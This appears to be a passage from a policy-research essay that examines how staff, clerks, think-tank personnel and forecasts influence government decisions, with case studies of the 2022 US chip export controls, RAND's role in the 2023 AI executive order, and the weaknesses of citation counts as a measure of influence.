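Supreme Court clerks resemble policy fellows more closely than judges do. Clerks usually serve for a year, research cases, draft documents and have no vote. In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) inferred clerks' politics from their political donations and asked whether justices vote differently when their clerks change.

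Here too there is a selection problem, since a justice who is becoming more conservative will probably hire more conservative clerks. Bonica and colleagues use the timing of hiring to address it. Justices choose their clerks before the term in which the clerks serve, so the justices' votes in that term can't influence the choice. In a 2016 version of the study, they estimated that a justice would cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones. That is between two and four votes over 100 cases, and a justice who replaced one moderate clerk with another would change fewer.

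Clerks' influence varied by case, though, and was substantial in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. If justices were just delegating decisions they didn't care about, we would expect clerks to have the most influence in the cases that interested them least. The researchers therefore think that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them.

An older study, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the politics of 532 former clerks to estimate that their effect was roughly a third of the effect of the justices' own ideology. This figure is not directly comparable to the 4% because the two measure different things. The older estimate also allows for selection by controlling for the justices' own policy preferences. If that control misses a recent change in a justice's views, the estimate attributes the effect of that change to the clerks.

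### Staff who move between House offices

Montgomery and Nyhan looked for staff influence in Congress by following aides who moved between offices. If a chief of staff leaves one representative for another, the new office may start to behave like the old one. They used House employment records that begin in 1993 to study the Congresses from 1997 to 2010, and linked two members if the same senior aide had worked for both within about six years. Then they tested whether linked members were more alike than their party, seniority, district and other characteristics would predict.

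On one outcome, a score for legislative effectiveness, representatives tended to score slightly higher when the members to whom they were linked did. The score reflects how many bills a member sponsors, how important the bills are and how far they get, and it averages about 1. If the members linked to a representative all scored one point higher, the model predicts that she would score 0.043 points higher, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.10.

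The results for voting were weaker. Links through senior staff had no detectable effect on how members voted (estimate −0.003). When Montgomery and Nyhan added more junior policy staff, the estimate for voting rose to 0.028, which was reliably above zero, but the estimate for effectiveness fell to 0.013, which wasn't. They suggest that senior staff do the negotiating that gets bills passed, while policy staff advise on the hundreds of obscure votes. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they had no theoretical basis for deciding in advance which staff to count, and testing two definitions on two outcomes gave them four chances to find an effect.

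They also tested whether offices were already alike before exchanging a senior aide. The estimate was 0.027. The true value could easily be zero, but it could also be as large as the main result, so members may be hiring from offices they already resemble. A later test of the same idea in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico found no consistent sign that legislators who share staff vote alike. In some versions of the test, they voted less alike than expected.

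Kao and Ji reached a much larger number with a related method. They used the House's quarterly accounts from 2016 to 2022, which cover 732 representatives and about 15,000 personal staff, of whom roughly 2,800 changed offices. If an office introduces more bills after a staffer arrives, and her old office introduces fewer, she was probably productive. By adding up such estimates, they attribute at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices to staff, and the rest to the representatives. The effect appears as soon as a staffer joins and lasts until she leaves. Output wasn't already rising before she came, which makes it less likely that productive staff simply choose offices that are already improving.

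The 40% and the 0.043 don't conflict, because Kao and Ji estimate how much an office's whole personal staff contributes to the number of bills it writes, while Montgomery and Nyhan estimate how much more alike in effectiveness two members become when they share a senior aide, usually just one. For the personnel channel, the content of bills matters more than their number, and most bills die in committee anyway. Kao and Ji find that representatives account for most of the differences in what offices propose on the usual left–right scale, and that staff mostly pull the more extreme offices towards the middle of their party. But on issues that divide the parties less, staff account for about 80% of the differences.

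They suggest that voters are the reason for this. Representatives' positions closely follow how their districts vote, but the positions of their staff, who don't stand for election, do not. Staffers therefore have the most room to influence policy where voters aren't paying attention.

### Officials who disagree with the government

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched American personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. It found the expected turnover among political appointees when the presidency changed hands, but no political cycle in the civil service. A new president therefore inherits the civil servants, and at any time a sizeable share of officials belong to the opposing party.

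Spenkuch and colleagues tested whether political alignment with the president affects officials' work by following procurement officers, who manage government purchases. When the presidency changes party, an officer who was on the president's side is now on the opposite one, or the reverse, while doing the same job. Since the officer already had the post, selection into the job doesn't distort the comparison. Contracts ran later and further over budget when the officer and the president were on opposite sides. In the 2021 working paper, cost overruns under these officers were 8% above the average overrun. If contracts typically exceed their budgets by $100,000, a misaligned officer's would exceed them by about $108,000.

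The officers didn't choose different contractors or types of contract. Spenkuch and colleagues attribute the overruns to morale, arguing that people put less effort into a mission they don't share. So officials' politics affected how well they carried out a policy but left the policy much as it was, which may be because government purchasing is closely regulated. The finding also means that a minister who staffs an AI testing team with people who think the danger is imaginary might get the team she asked for but find that it works slowly.

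Officials who write regulations have more discretion. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that American agencies often assign even important new rules to career officials who are politically at odds with the president. These rules take longer, use more words, draw more negative public comments and are more likely to end up in court. The officials may be stalling, or agencies may be giving their hardest rules to their most experienced people, whatever their politics. The study offers some support for the second explanation, since agency leaders often have to choose between an official who agrees with them and one who knows the subject, and they tend to choose expertise.

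If ministers also hire AI specialists for their knowledge, some of the people they appoint will hold views that the ministers don't share. Selection is then a smaller problem than it was with the finance ministers, because the government didn't choose the specialists for their beliefs.

Leaders who distrust their staff can turn to outside experts. Feinstein and Wood (2023) studied what they call divided agencies, where political appointees and civil servants are ideologically far apart. These agencies tend to extend the period for making a rule and to accept late comments, which gives appointees more time to hear from outside experts who share their politics. They also issue fewer and shorter rules, but complete the rules they propose as often as other agencies do. An appointee who suspects that forecasts have too much influence on the AI team can likewise consult a sceptical outside expert.

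### From judges and clerks to AI fellows

Scientists have worked in Congress as fellows for half a century, but there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how they change what their offices do. Kao and Ji's method would miss many of them because it relies on House payments, and a fellow paid by the Horizon Institute isn't on the House payroll. If she wrote five bills, the method would attribute them to the representative or the rest of the staff.

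The judges' results probably overstate how much a congressional fellow could change policy. A judge who comes to believe that regulation is costly can vote that way immediately and can't be fired for it, whereas a fellow who believes that human-level AI is five years away has to convince a legislative director, who has to convince the member, who has one vote among 435. The clerks are a closer comparison, and their effect was two to four votes in 100 at the extremes. But a justice has only a handful of advisers, while a House office can employ up to 18 full-time staff. Kao and Ji also find that staff within an office can largely substitute for one another, so if the fellow hadn't come, somebody else might have written a similar bill.

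However, serving for only a year is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the average House staffer stays for just over two years and holds any one job title for 1.3 years, and new staff affect an office's output immediately. Whom a staffer works for matters more than how long they stay. Kao and Ji estimate that good staff achieve most when they work for an effective representative, so one fellow with a committee chair may achieve more than several in offices that rarely pass bills.

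AI policy in 2023 also ought to have favoured staff influence, because it was technical, few voters were asking about it, and the parties hadn't settled into opposing positions. Kao and Ji's results suggest that this influence will shrink as voters take an interest. The clerk study seems to suggest the opposite, since clerks have the most influence in prominent cases. The results may differ because justices never face an election. A prominent case makes a justice think harder and perhaps ask more people, while a prominent issue gives a representative a reason to do what voters want. If so, a fellow will have the most influence with a member who cares about AI, hasn't made up her mind and isn't yet hearing about it from voters.

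Senior specialists in an agency have more discretion than the clerk but less than the judge. Irving could decide to work on safety cases without waiting for a vote in Parliament, but he works within a remit that ministers wrote and can rewrite, as they did in 2025 when they told the institute not to focus on bias. Chwieroth's argument about coherent teams may also apply to the institute, because a fellow who expects powerful AI soon has to keep arguing for that view unless most of her team shares it.

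These studies measured party, political leaning or training in a broad school of thought, not beliefs about AI or the timing of anything. The difference matters most for the study of judges. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded judges partly because it is a general way of thinking, which a judge could apply to both pollution and burglary cases. A forecast date is much narrower and bears on little besides how soon to act. A reader will find a use for a general picture of how AI advances and what tends to go wrong far more often than for a date.

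## Chip export controls and the 2023 US AI order, where report authors held office

When Ben Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, he already believed that AI would keep improving as developers trained it with more computing power, which made access to advanced chips a matter of national security. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale of such chips to China. Buchanan, who later became President Biden's special adviser on AI, was one of the officials who had pushed for the restrictions.

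He and several of his new colleagues had already published on the subject. Once they held office, they could influence a decision without anyone reading their reports, so it is hard to tell whether their arguments reached decision-makers through the reports or in person. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 is similarly hard to classify. RAND staff helped draft it from outside government, but some of RAND's AI experts had worked in the White House.

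### What CSET published on chips

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, opened in 2019 with Jason Matheny as its founding director. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all its money, with $55 million before the launch and $42 million in 2021. CSET says it decides for itself what to research and recommend.

Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET with degrees in physics and law, wrote repeatedly about chips. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn noted in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories but needed American, Japanese and Dutch machines to run them. If those three countries refused to sell the machines, China would find it nearly impossible to make advanced chips for the foreseeable future. A CSET brief singled out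 the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential ones.

Khan published two more reports in January 2021, the month Biden took office. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan 2021) mapped the points at which the United States and its allies had the most leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) recommended that governments use this leverage by first denying China the equipment, materials and software for making advanced chips. China would then have to keep importing the chips, and the exporting countries could decide which Chinese buyers got them. Khan expected this dependence to last because, by his figures, 65% of China's initial subsidies had gone to chip factories and only 8% to equipment and materials.

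Khan wanted narrow limits on the chips themselves. He favored restricting sales to buyers such as the Chinese military and for uses such as designing nuclear weapons or running mass surveillance, but he thought the United States should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". He listed AI as one of several technologies that need advanced chips, along with 5G and hypersonic weapons. His argument did not depend on any forecast of when AI will match human abilities.

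### Who moved to the White House

Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, according to *Tarun Chhabra*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF. Khan also joined the council's staff, and IFP's *Saif Khan* lists his subjects there as chips, AI and quantum computing.

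The White House would have had staff working on chips and China even if CSET had never existed, because other people who worked on the controls had come by a different route. CFR's *Chris McGuire* credits McGuire with crafting and implementing the administration's chip export controls while at the National Security Council. He had earlier been research director at the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress that urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny had been one of its commissioners. According to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, Krueger had advised the council on export controls since 2020, under both Trump and Biden.

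Buchanan had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described records of his appointment that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny hired Buchanan on an IPA assignment and asked him to help craft the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

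The reimbursement matters because the newspaper was concerned about who was backing Buchanan. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips. But taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, whereas Horizon pays its own fellows. He was, however, on leave from a professorship at a university that received Open Philanthropy grants.

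Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same hiring authority to bring in AI experts.

The dates partly support him. Khan and Flynn made their case in April 2020, and Buchanan published his argument about computing power in *Foreign Affairs* that summer. Anthropic did not yet exist, so neither argument can have been written to protect an investment in it. A donor can still influence policy by funding people who already share the donor's views, as the newspaper acknowledged, and this requires no instructions.

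The appointment records show who hired Buchanan, on what terms and for what task, but not what he believed when he arrived or what he changed once there.

### How the 2022 rule differed from the reports

The October 2022 rule restricted exports of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items for Chinese supercomputers. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip development in China without a licence, the American Institute of Physics reported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that the items helped China to modernise its military, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. The bureau revised the controls in October 2023.

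Press accounts sometimes confuse the 2022 controls with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded. That rule would have limited AI chip exports to nearly every country, exempting only 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). The Washington Examiner wrote that Trump had "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" just after discussing Buchanan's part in limiting sales to China, so a reader would naturally conclude that Trump had scrapped the 2022 controls.

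The 2022 chip rule went much further than Khan had recommended. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan described the policy as essentially cutting China off from the technology. Chinese companies with peaceful commercial uses for the best chips lost access along with the military. Khan may have changed his mind, or colleagues who wanted stricter controls may have prevailed; Buchanan called his own position "maximalist". Officials may also have seen no safe way to allow only peaceful sales, because they thought any chip sold to a company might end up with the army. In explaining the rule, the bureau cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms share technology with the armed forces.

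The government was more cautious about chipmaking equipment, which Khan had wanted to control first. It could have blocked almost all chipmaking machines from China with the rule it used for chips, which covers foreign products made with American technology. Instead it negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese. That was closer to Khan's advice to act with allies, but ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, said that exports of the machines to China doubled after the controls began. Buchanan wished the government had been more aggressive on equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, which it restricted only a couple of years later.

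A poor match between a report and a policy is weak evidence that the report's author had no influence, because officials can change their minds after writing a report. Comparing Khan's 2021 brief with the rule, for example, might suggest that the government rejected his advice on chips, even though he was on the National Security Council's staff.

### Rivalry with China or beliefs about AI

Washington was already tightening controls on China's chip industry before the CSET group arrived. American Affairs reported that China hawks in the first Trump administration used American dominance of parts of the supply chain as leverage to punish particular Chinese companies and resist Beijing's subsidies, and officials could pursue both aims while expecting very little of AI.

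Officials who defended the controls in public mostly used the same terms. According to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for the controls, cited national security as the reason for acting before allies had agreed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few foundational technologies.

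Sullivan had also spoken in September 2022 about keeping "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the controls were designed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time. Wanting a large lead in AI implies a belief that AI will matter, but not necessarily a view on how soon.

Buchanan gives the most direct evidence about beliefs. He told ChinaTalk that he became interested in AI around 2015 and was convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws". He singled out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic. It found that a language model's errors shrink along a regular curve as its developers add computing power. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, then showed what a large investment could achieve. Buchanan said this was enough to give him and others heading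 for the Biden administration "conviction about the importance of computing power".

By his own account, Buchanan formed the view from published research before taking office and acted on it afterwards, as the personnel channel requires. Whether the view was derived from a forecast depends on how strictly one uses the term. A scaling law estimates how much better a model will get with ten times the computing power, but getting a date from it requires assuming how quickly companies will spend the money. Still, anyone who expects the curve to continue is predicting that AI will improve, and Buchanan said that they could "project forward" from it.

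But he insisted that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The administration had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the same chips, before considering very powerful AI. He said everything in that justification was true.

What officials said may be unreliable, both then and later. In 2022 few people in government cared about AI, so an official who wanted the controls because of AI had good reason to cite nuclear weapons instead. By late 2025 the early believers looked far-sighted, so Buchanan had some incentive to remember being one. He also disclosed that he now advises Anthropic, among other companies. His 2020 article is better evidence than the interview because he published it before he knew how things would turn out.

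The choice of chips doesn't settle the question, because a powerful processor can both train an AI model and simulate a warhead. The rule's scope may be slightly better evidence. The earlier approach described by *American Affairs* targeted companies for particular conduct, while the 2022 rule restricted exports of a whole class of chips to a whole country. An official who expects computing power to determine who leads in AI has an obvious reason to make that change, though worries about military-civil fusion would also support it.

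OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the controls, so public excitement about it, the simplest alternative explanation, can't have prompted them. That leaves much less room for events to explain the controls than to explain most later AI policy, which was made when officials could see for themselves what the systems did.

Buchanan said the process began when a small group, including Chhabra, McGuire, Khan and himself, arrived in 2021 already convinced. Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the attention. They then had to persuade other agencies, and in one meeting someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that what they were doing was practice. Buchanan thinks he rose in the White House because he could explain AI to people like Sullivan and the president, who had many other issues to manage.

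Rivalry with China probably explains why senior officials were willing to approve the controls, but beliefs about computing power better explain why a handful of staff spent nearly two years pressing for them. Without those staff, the government would very likely still have imposed more chip controls, but perhaps later and aimed at companies one by one.

Buchanan's better-known statements about timing come from March 2025, when Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. The Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* summarised Buchanan as thinking AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Trump's second term. In an excerpt posted as *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, Klein, not Buchanan, used the phrase "two- to three-year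 time frame", and Buchanan said the Biden administration had been preparing for something that wouldn't arrive during its time in office.

By 2025 he had seen ChatGPT and its successors and had received four years of government briefings, so his expectations that year are a poor guide to what he expected in 2022. His account of the controls also does not depend on a date.

The evidence for the personnel channel is the appointments, the appointees' earlier publications and Buchanan's first-hand account. A draft of the rule showing what any of them added would be much stronger evidence. There is less evidence for the document channel. CSET sent the Bureau of Industry and Security a comment on the security of chip supply chains, so at least one of its texts reached the agency that issued the rule. But Buchanan remembers senior officials listening to the group, and doesn't credit any report with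 persuading them.

Searching the rule for citations would reveal little about either channel. The passage explaining the restrictions attributes them to "extensive United States government consideration" and names no outside author. Even a footnote to CSET would not distinguish between the two channels, because Khan could have suggested it himself.

### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

Matheny became RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked in the Biden White House. Before that, he managed research on AI and on forecasting science and technology for an intelligence research agency. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

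Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Most public information about RAND's part in it comes from Politico's reporting that December and a 2024 letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Cruz's summary of the reporting, a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. Cruz added that, a few days before Biden signed, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with drafting.

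A RAND spokesperson described a more modest role, saying that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimise RAND's work. Both accounts could be accurate. An expert who thinks companies should report large training runs may well send the recommendation as draft text for an order, and officials may then rewrite it. Someone would have to compare RAND's drafts with the final order to know how much of its text survived. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order.

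Most of his letter accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor Americans through AI rules, and accuses RAND of having helped it police speech on social media. Those accusations don't bear on who wrote section 4, but they do show that readers of the letter are getting an opponent's paraphrase of RAND's explanation.

The central requirement of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) was that companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who possessed the finished model, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical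 maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take between 11 and 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The Commerce Department could change these thresholds. The order used them as a proxy for its real concern, models able to help people make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Nobody can test a model for such abilities before it exists, but a company knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use.

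### Testing Cruz's claim against the two texts

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations, and Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six".

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Required owners to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. Told Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models, and their foreign resellers would verify foreign customers' identities | Both include reporting. The order's customer checks covered only foreigners, and it didn't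 require owners to secure their clusters |
| Make developers of powerful models protect them from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Required developers to tell the government how they protected models above 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold, but a duty to describe security and not to provide it |
| Have independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and possibly hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their safety test results. Told a federal standards agency to write testing guidelines | Both include testing. The order didn't require independent assessment or let the government hold back a model |
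| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No safe harbour in sections 4.2 to 4.4, which cover reporting, infrastructure and weapons risks | No match in those sections |
| Make companies that synthesise genes, and makers of synthesis machines, check their customers | Told officials to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders and customers. Research funded by federal agencies would have to use suppliers that followed it | Same aim, but binding only through research funding |
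| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs of a pathogen | Covered screening of genetic sequences in the same framework, without setting a length | Same aim, with the details left to officials |

Cruz was right about five of the six recommendations if "captures" means that the order dealt with the same subject. But he was wrong about all six if it means that the government adopted what Alstott proposed, because each time Alstott asked for something stronger or something the order's corresponding sections left out.

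The difference is largest for the third recommendation. Alstott compared independent assessment of AI models to rocket launch reviews by the Federal Aviation Administration, which can stop a launch. Under the order, the government could only read test results that companies reported. The order left the harder decision for later by directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend rules for overseeing the training and release of models that might help make weapons.

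Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the reporting duty was a light burden, citing one chief executive's estimate that compliance would take about one employee-day a year. If that estimate is roughly right, the duty can't have done much to shut out smaller competitors, contrary to what Cruz suspected. The assessments Alstott wanted would have been a much heavier burden.

The number 10²⁶ is the most specific detail the two texts share. Alstott described it as several times more computing power than anyone had used for an AI system before. A threshold at that level exempts every existing model and covers only larger ones. The order cites no forecast, but it contains one in the sense that whoever chose this threshold expected larger models to come and to be more dangerous.

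Even so, two people could arrive at 10²⁶ separately, because there are few round numbers just above the training compute of the largest existing models. Both texts also set a threshold for clusters, but these match less closely. If an advanced chip in 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision then common in training, Alstott's 10,000 chips would reach 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold. An unusual number, or an error repeated in both texts, would be better evidence of copying.

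Alstott could also have taken some of his recommendations from the draft order. If RAND staff were already working with the White House on the order in September, he may have known what officials were considering and recommended parts of it in public. The dates of the final texts don't rule this out, because officials were preparing the order before Biden signed it.

Both texts may also draw on earlier ones, and two documents that draw on the same source will resemble each other even if nobody working on one has read the other. The order's rules for cloud companies build on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to make these companies keep better records of foreign customers. The order's framework for gene synthesis was to incorporate existing government guidance. Alstott says in his testimony that it builds on testimony Matheny had already given.

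The comparison therefore fits Politico's report on RAND's drafts but is only weak evidence for it. The order covers both computing thresholds and gene synthesis. If it had covered neither, the report that RAND had a large part in section 4 would be hard to believe. As it stands, RAND may have had a large part, or a small one in provisions that officials already wanted.

### How RAND's advice reached the order

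Alstott and his colleagues were outside government when they sent their drafts, so their advice came through the document channel. Their earlier jobs probably helped them get a hearing, because they knew the White House and some of the people in it. Matheny had hired Buchanan, who was by then working on AI policy with the president's chief of staff.

The personnel channel may also have operated through the officials who received RAND's drafts. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a core purpose of government is to manage unlikely disasters that nobody else has an incentive to address, including AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks. An official who already thinks this will see more merit in a draft about reporting dangerous models than one who thinks the danger is imaginary. Buchanan might also have written something similar without RAND. The order that Biden signed may have required both his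 views and RAND's drafts, or either might have been enough.

The evidence for the document channel is Politico's reporting of written drafts, Matheny's acknowledgement as Cruz describes it, and RAND's narrower statement that it made recommendations. The evidence for the personnel channel is the careers of Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan, and Buchanan's later defence of the reporting duty. No public source shows which sentence of the order came from whom. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

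Section 4 of the order cites statutes, earlier executive orders and the government's own technical frameworks in its provisions on reporting, infrastructure and weapons risks, but no think tanks, so a citation search would not find RAND. A search of RAND's publications would find Alstott's testimony, but not a proposal for licensing advanced AI that he had written that April and said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told recipients of one email that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final.

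## Why citation counts misjudge a forecast's influence

Section 4 of Biden's 2023 AI order doesn't name RAND, although RAND staff had sent the White House drafts. Researchers now count mentions of a piece of work across millions of documents to judge how much it has influenced policy, a method called citation-based attribution. The method takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. For an AI forecast, though, the count may be too low because officials absorbed the forecast without citing it, or too high because they cited it after making up their minds, and the count alone doesn't show which.

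### How Overton finds and matches references

The main database for this work is Overton, which Euan Adie launched in 2019. It collects documents "written primarily for or by policymakers", including think-tank briefs, testimony and working papers as well as government reports. It held 17.5 million of them in June 2025, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

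Overton's software scans each document for text that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title, source and year. It then searches for a matching work in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and among the policy documents Overton already holds. According to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), a scholarly match must have a DOI, the permanent identifier journals give their articles.

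Many AI forecasts fail both tests. A scenario that exists only as a web page usually has no DOI, so it counts only if Overton has collected it as a policy document. Overton leaves out interactive websites with nothing to download and anything behind a login, and it collects blog posts only sometimes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and projects trends in AI, published more than a hundred outputs in 2025, of which 14 were reports or papers and 78 were newsletter issues or short notes on data. A government report could link to one of those notes in a footnote without Overton recording a match.

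Overton also leaves out news articles. The clearest public evidence that a forecast reached a senior official is JD Vance's remark in a newspaper interview that he had read "AI 2027".

### Which documents cite anything

Most policy documents cite no research. Murat and colleagues found that 7.7% of the documents cite scholarly work and 10.6% cite another policy document. Governments publish 86% of the documents in Overton, but only 4.7% of government documents cite research, compared with 21% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31% from think tanks. These figures imply that nearly half of the documents that cite research come from outside government. A long list of policy citations may therefore mostly show that other researchers have read a forecast.

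Adie told Tay (2021), in *Is your work influencing policy?*, that the closer a document is to legislation, the less likely it is to cite academic work. A statute sets out duties and penalties, and its drafters don't have to explain where a threshold came from. Executive orders, including the White House's 2023 order on AI, are similar. Overton doesn't make a special effort to collect statutes, and it can't collect internal memos because it takes only what is public on the web. Adie acknowledged that some policy activity will always be secret or leave no public record.

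Murat and colleagues suggest that government documents may cite little research because officials don't use much of it, or because they consult it and leave it out of the final text. The software also misses some references, especially in languages such as Japanese and Chinese. The database can't show how much each factor contributes, so the researchers suggest interviewing policymakers. Weiss's team interviewed officials in the 1970s, and most of those who used research couldn't name a specific use, so interviews may not settle the question either.

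References are also concentrated in a small share of documents. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) reports that 4.4% of the files in an earlier, smaller version of the database contained 89% of the scholarly references. A forecast listed in a bibliography of 600 works gets one citation from that document, the same as if it were the only source behind a recommendation.

Szomszor and Adie also compared citations with another measure of influence. British research councils ask the people they fund to report any effect their work has had on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the number of these reports had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of citations in Overton, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.22 for projects funded by the environmental research council to 0.66 for those funded by the engineering council.

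A correlation of 0.42 might be enough to compare large groups of projects, but it is much too weak to judge a single forecast. The two measures also overlap, because researchers can report a citation in a policy document as an effect on policy. The company that runs Overton paid for the study, though it would probably have preferred a higher correlation.

Citation counts can also understate a forecast's influence because forecasts go out of date. The works that policy documents cite are about ten years old on average. A study of early childhood may still be useful after ten years, but a forecast of what AI will do by 2027 won't be. Many works collect most of their citations sooner than the average suggests, but a forecast that officials took seriously for two years and then dropped could still end up with fewer citations than one that researchers discussed for ten years.

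### Citations and political parties

The number of citations also depends on the writer's politics. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, studied 49,345 reports and hearing documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 documents from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

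When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two-year Congress. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents on the same issues, so differences in subject matter explain only part of it. An election could therefore increase a forecast's citations even if the views of the committee's new leaders on AI had not changed in years.

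The parties also cite different work. Only 5% to 6% of the papers had citations from both sides, about half the share the researchers would expect if party made no difference. For example, when two think tanks wrote about the minimum wage, the left-leaning one mostly cited research on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning one mostly cited research on jobs. They had only one paper in common out of the 62 they cited between them.

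Each side may often decide first and look for sources afterwards, but a think tank that sincerely cares most about jobs would also cite research on jobs. Furnas and colleagues leave it to future research to separate "substantive" uses of science, which inform a position, from "strategic" ones, which defend it. Their data contain only the citation, which looks the same in both cases.

The committee documents also include witness statements. If a witness cites a forecast in written testimony, the database records a citation in a congressional document, even if no member or staffer has read the forecast.

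A forecast cited by both parties may not have influenced either, although such citations are harder to explain as one side's advocacy. They are also rare. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science* reports that both parties cited 6.7% of the nearly 200,000 papers in a later study, Furnas and Wang's *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026). But opponents can easily cite the same AI forecast. One party could cite the survey of AI researchers for its early date and the other for its late one, without either changing its mind.

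### What forecasting groups say about their own influence

Donors ask forecasting groups to measure their influence. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold argues that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results, whereas animal charities can count the hens that no longer live in cages.

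The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that collects forecasts from experts and from generalists with good forecasting records. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, its chief executive says FRI has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies, but can't publish the details. FRI can point to citations in reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report and some of RAND's work.

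The most specific public example concerns a foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Forecasters in an FRI tournament on risks to humanity expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks, cited the tournament in its public announcement, and told FRI that the forecasts had played a part in the decision. This is good evidence because it comes from the people who made the decision, although they were also paying FRI for other research.

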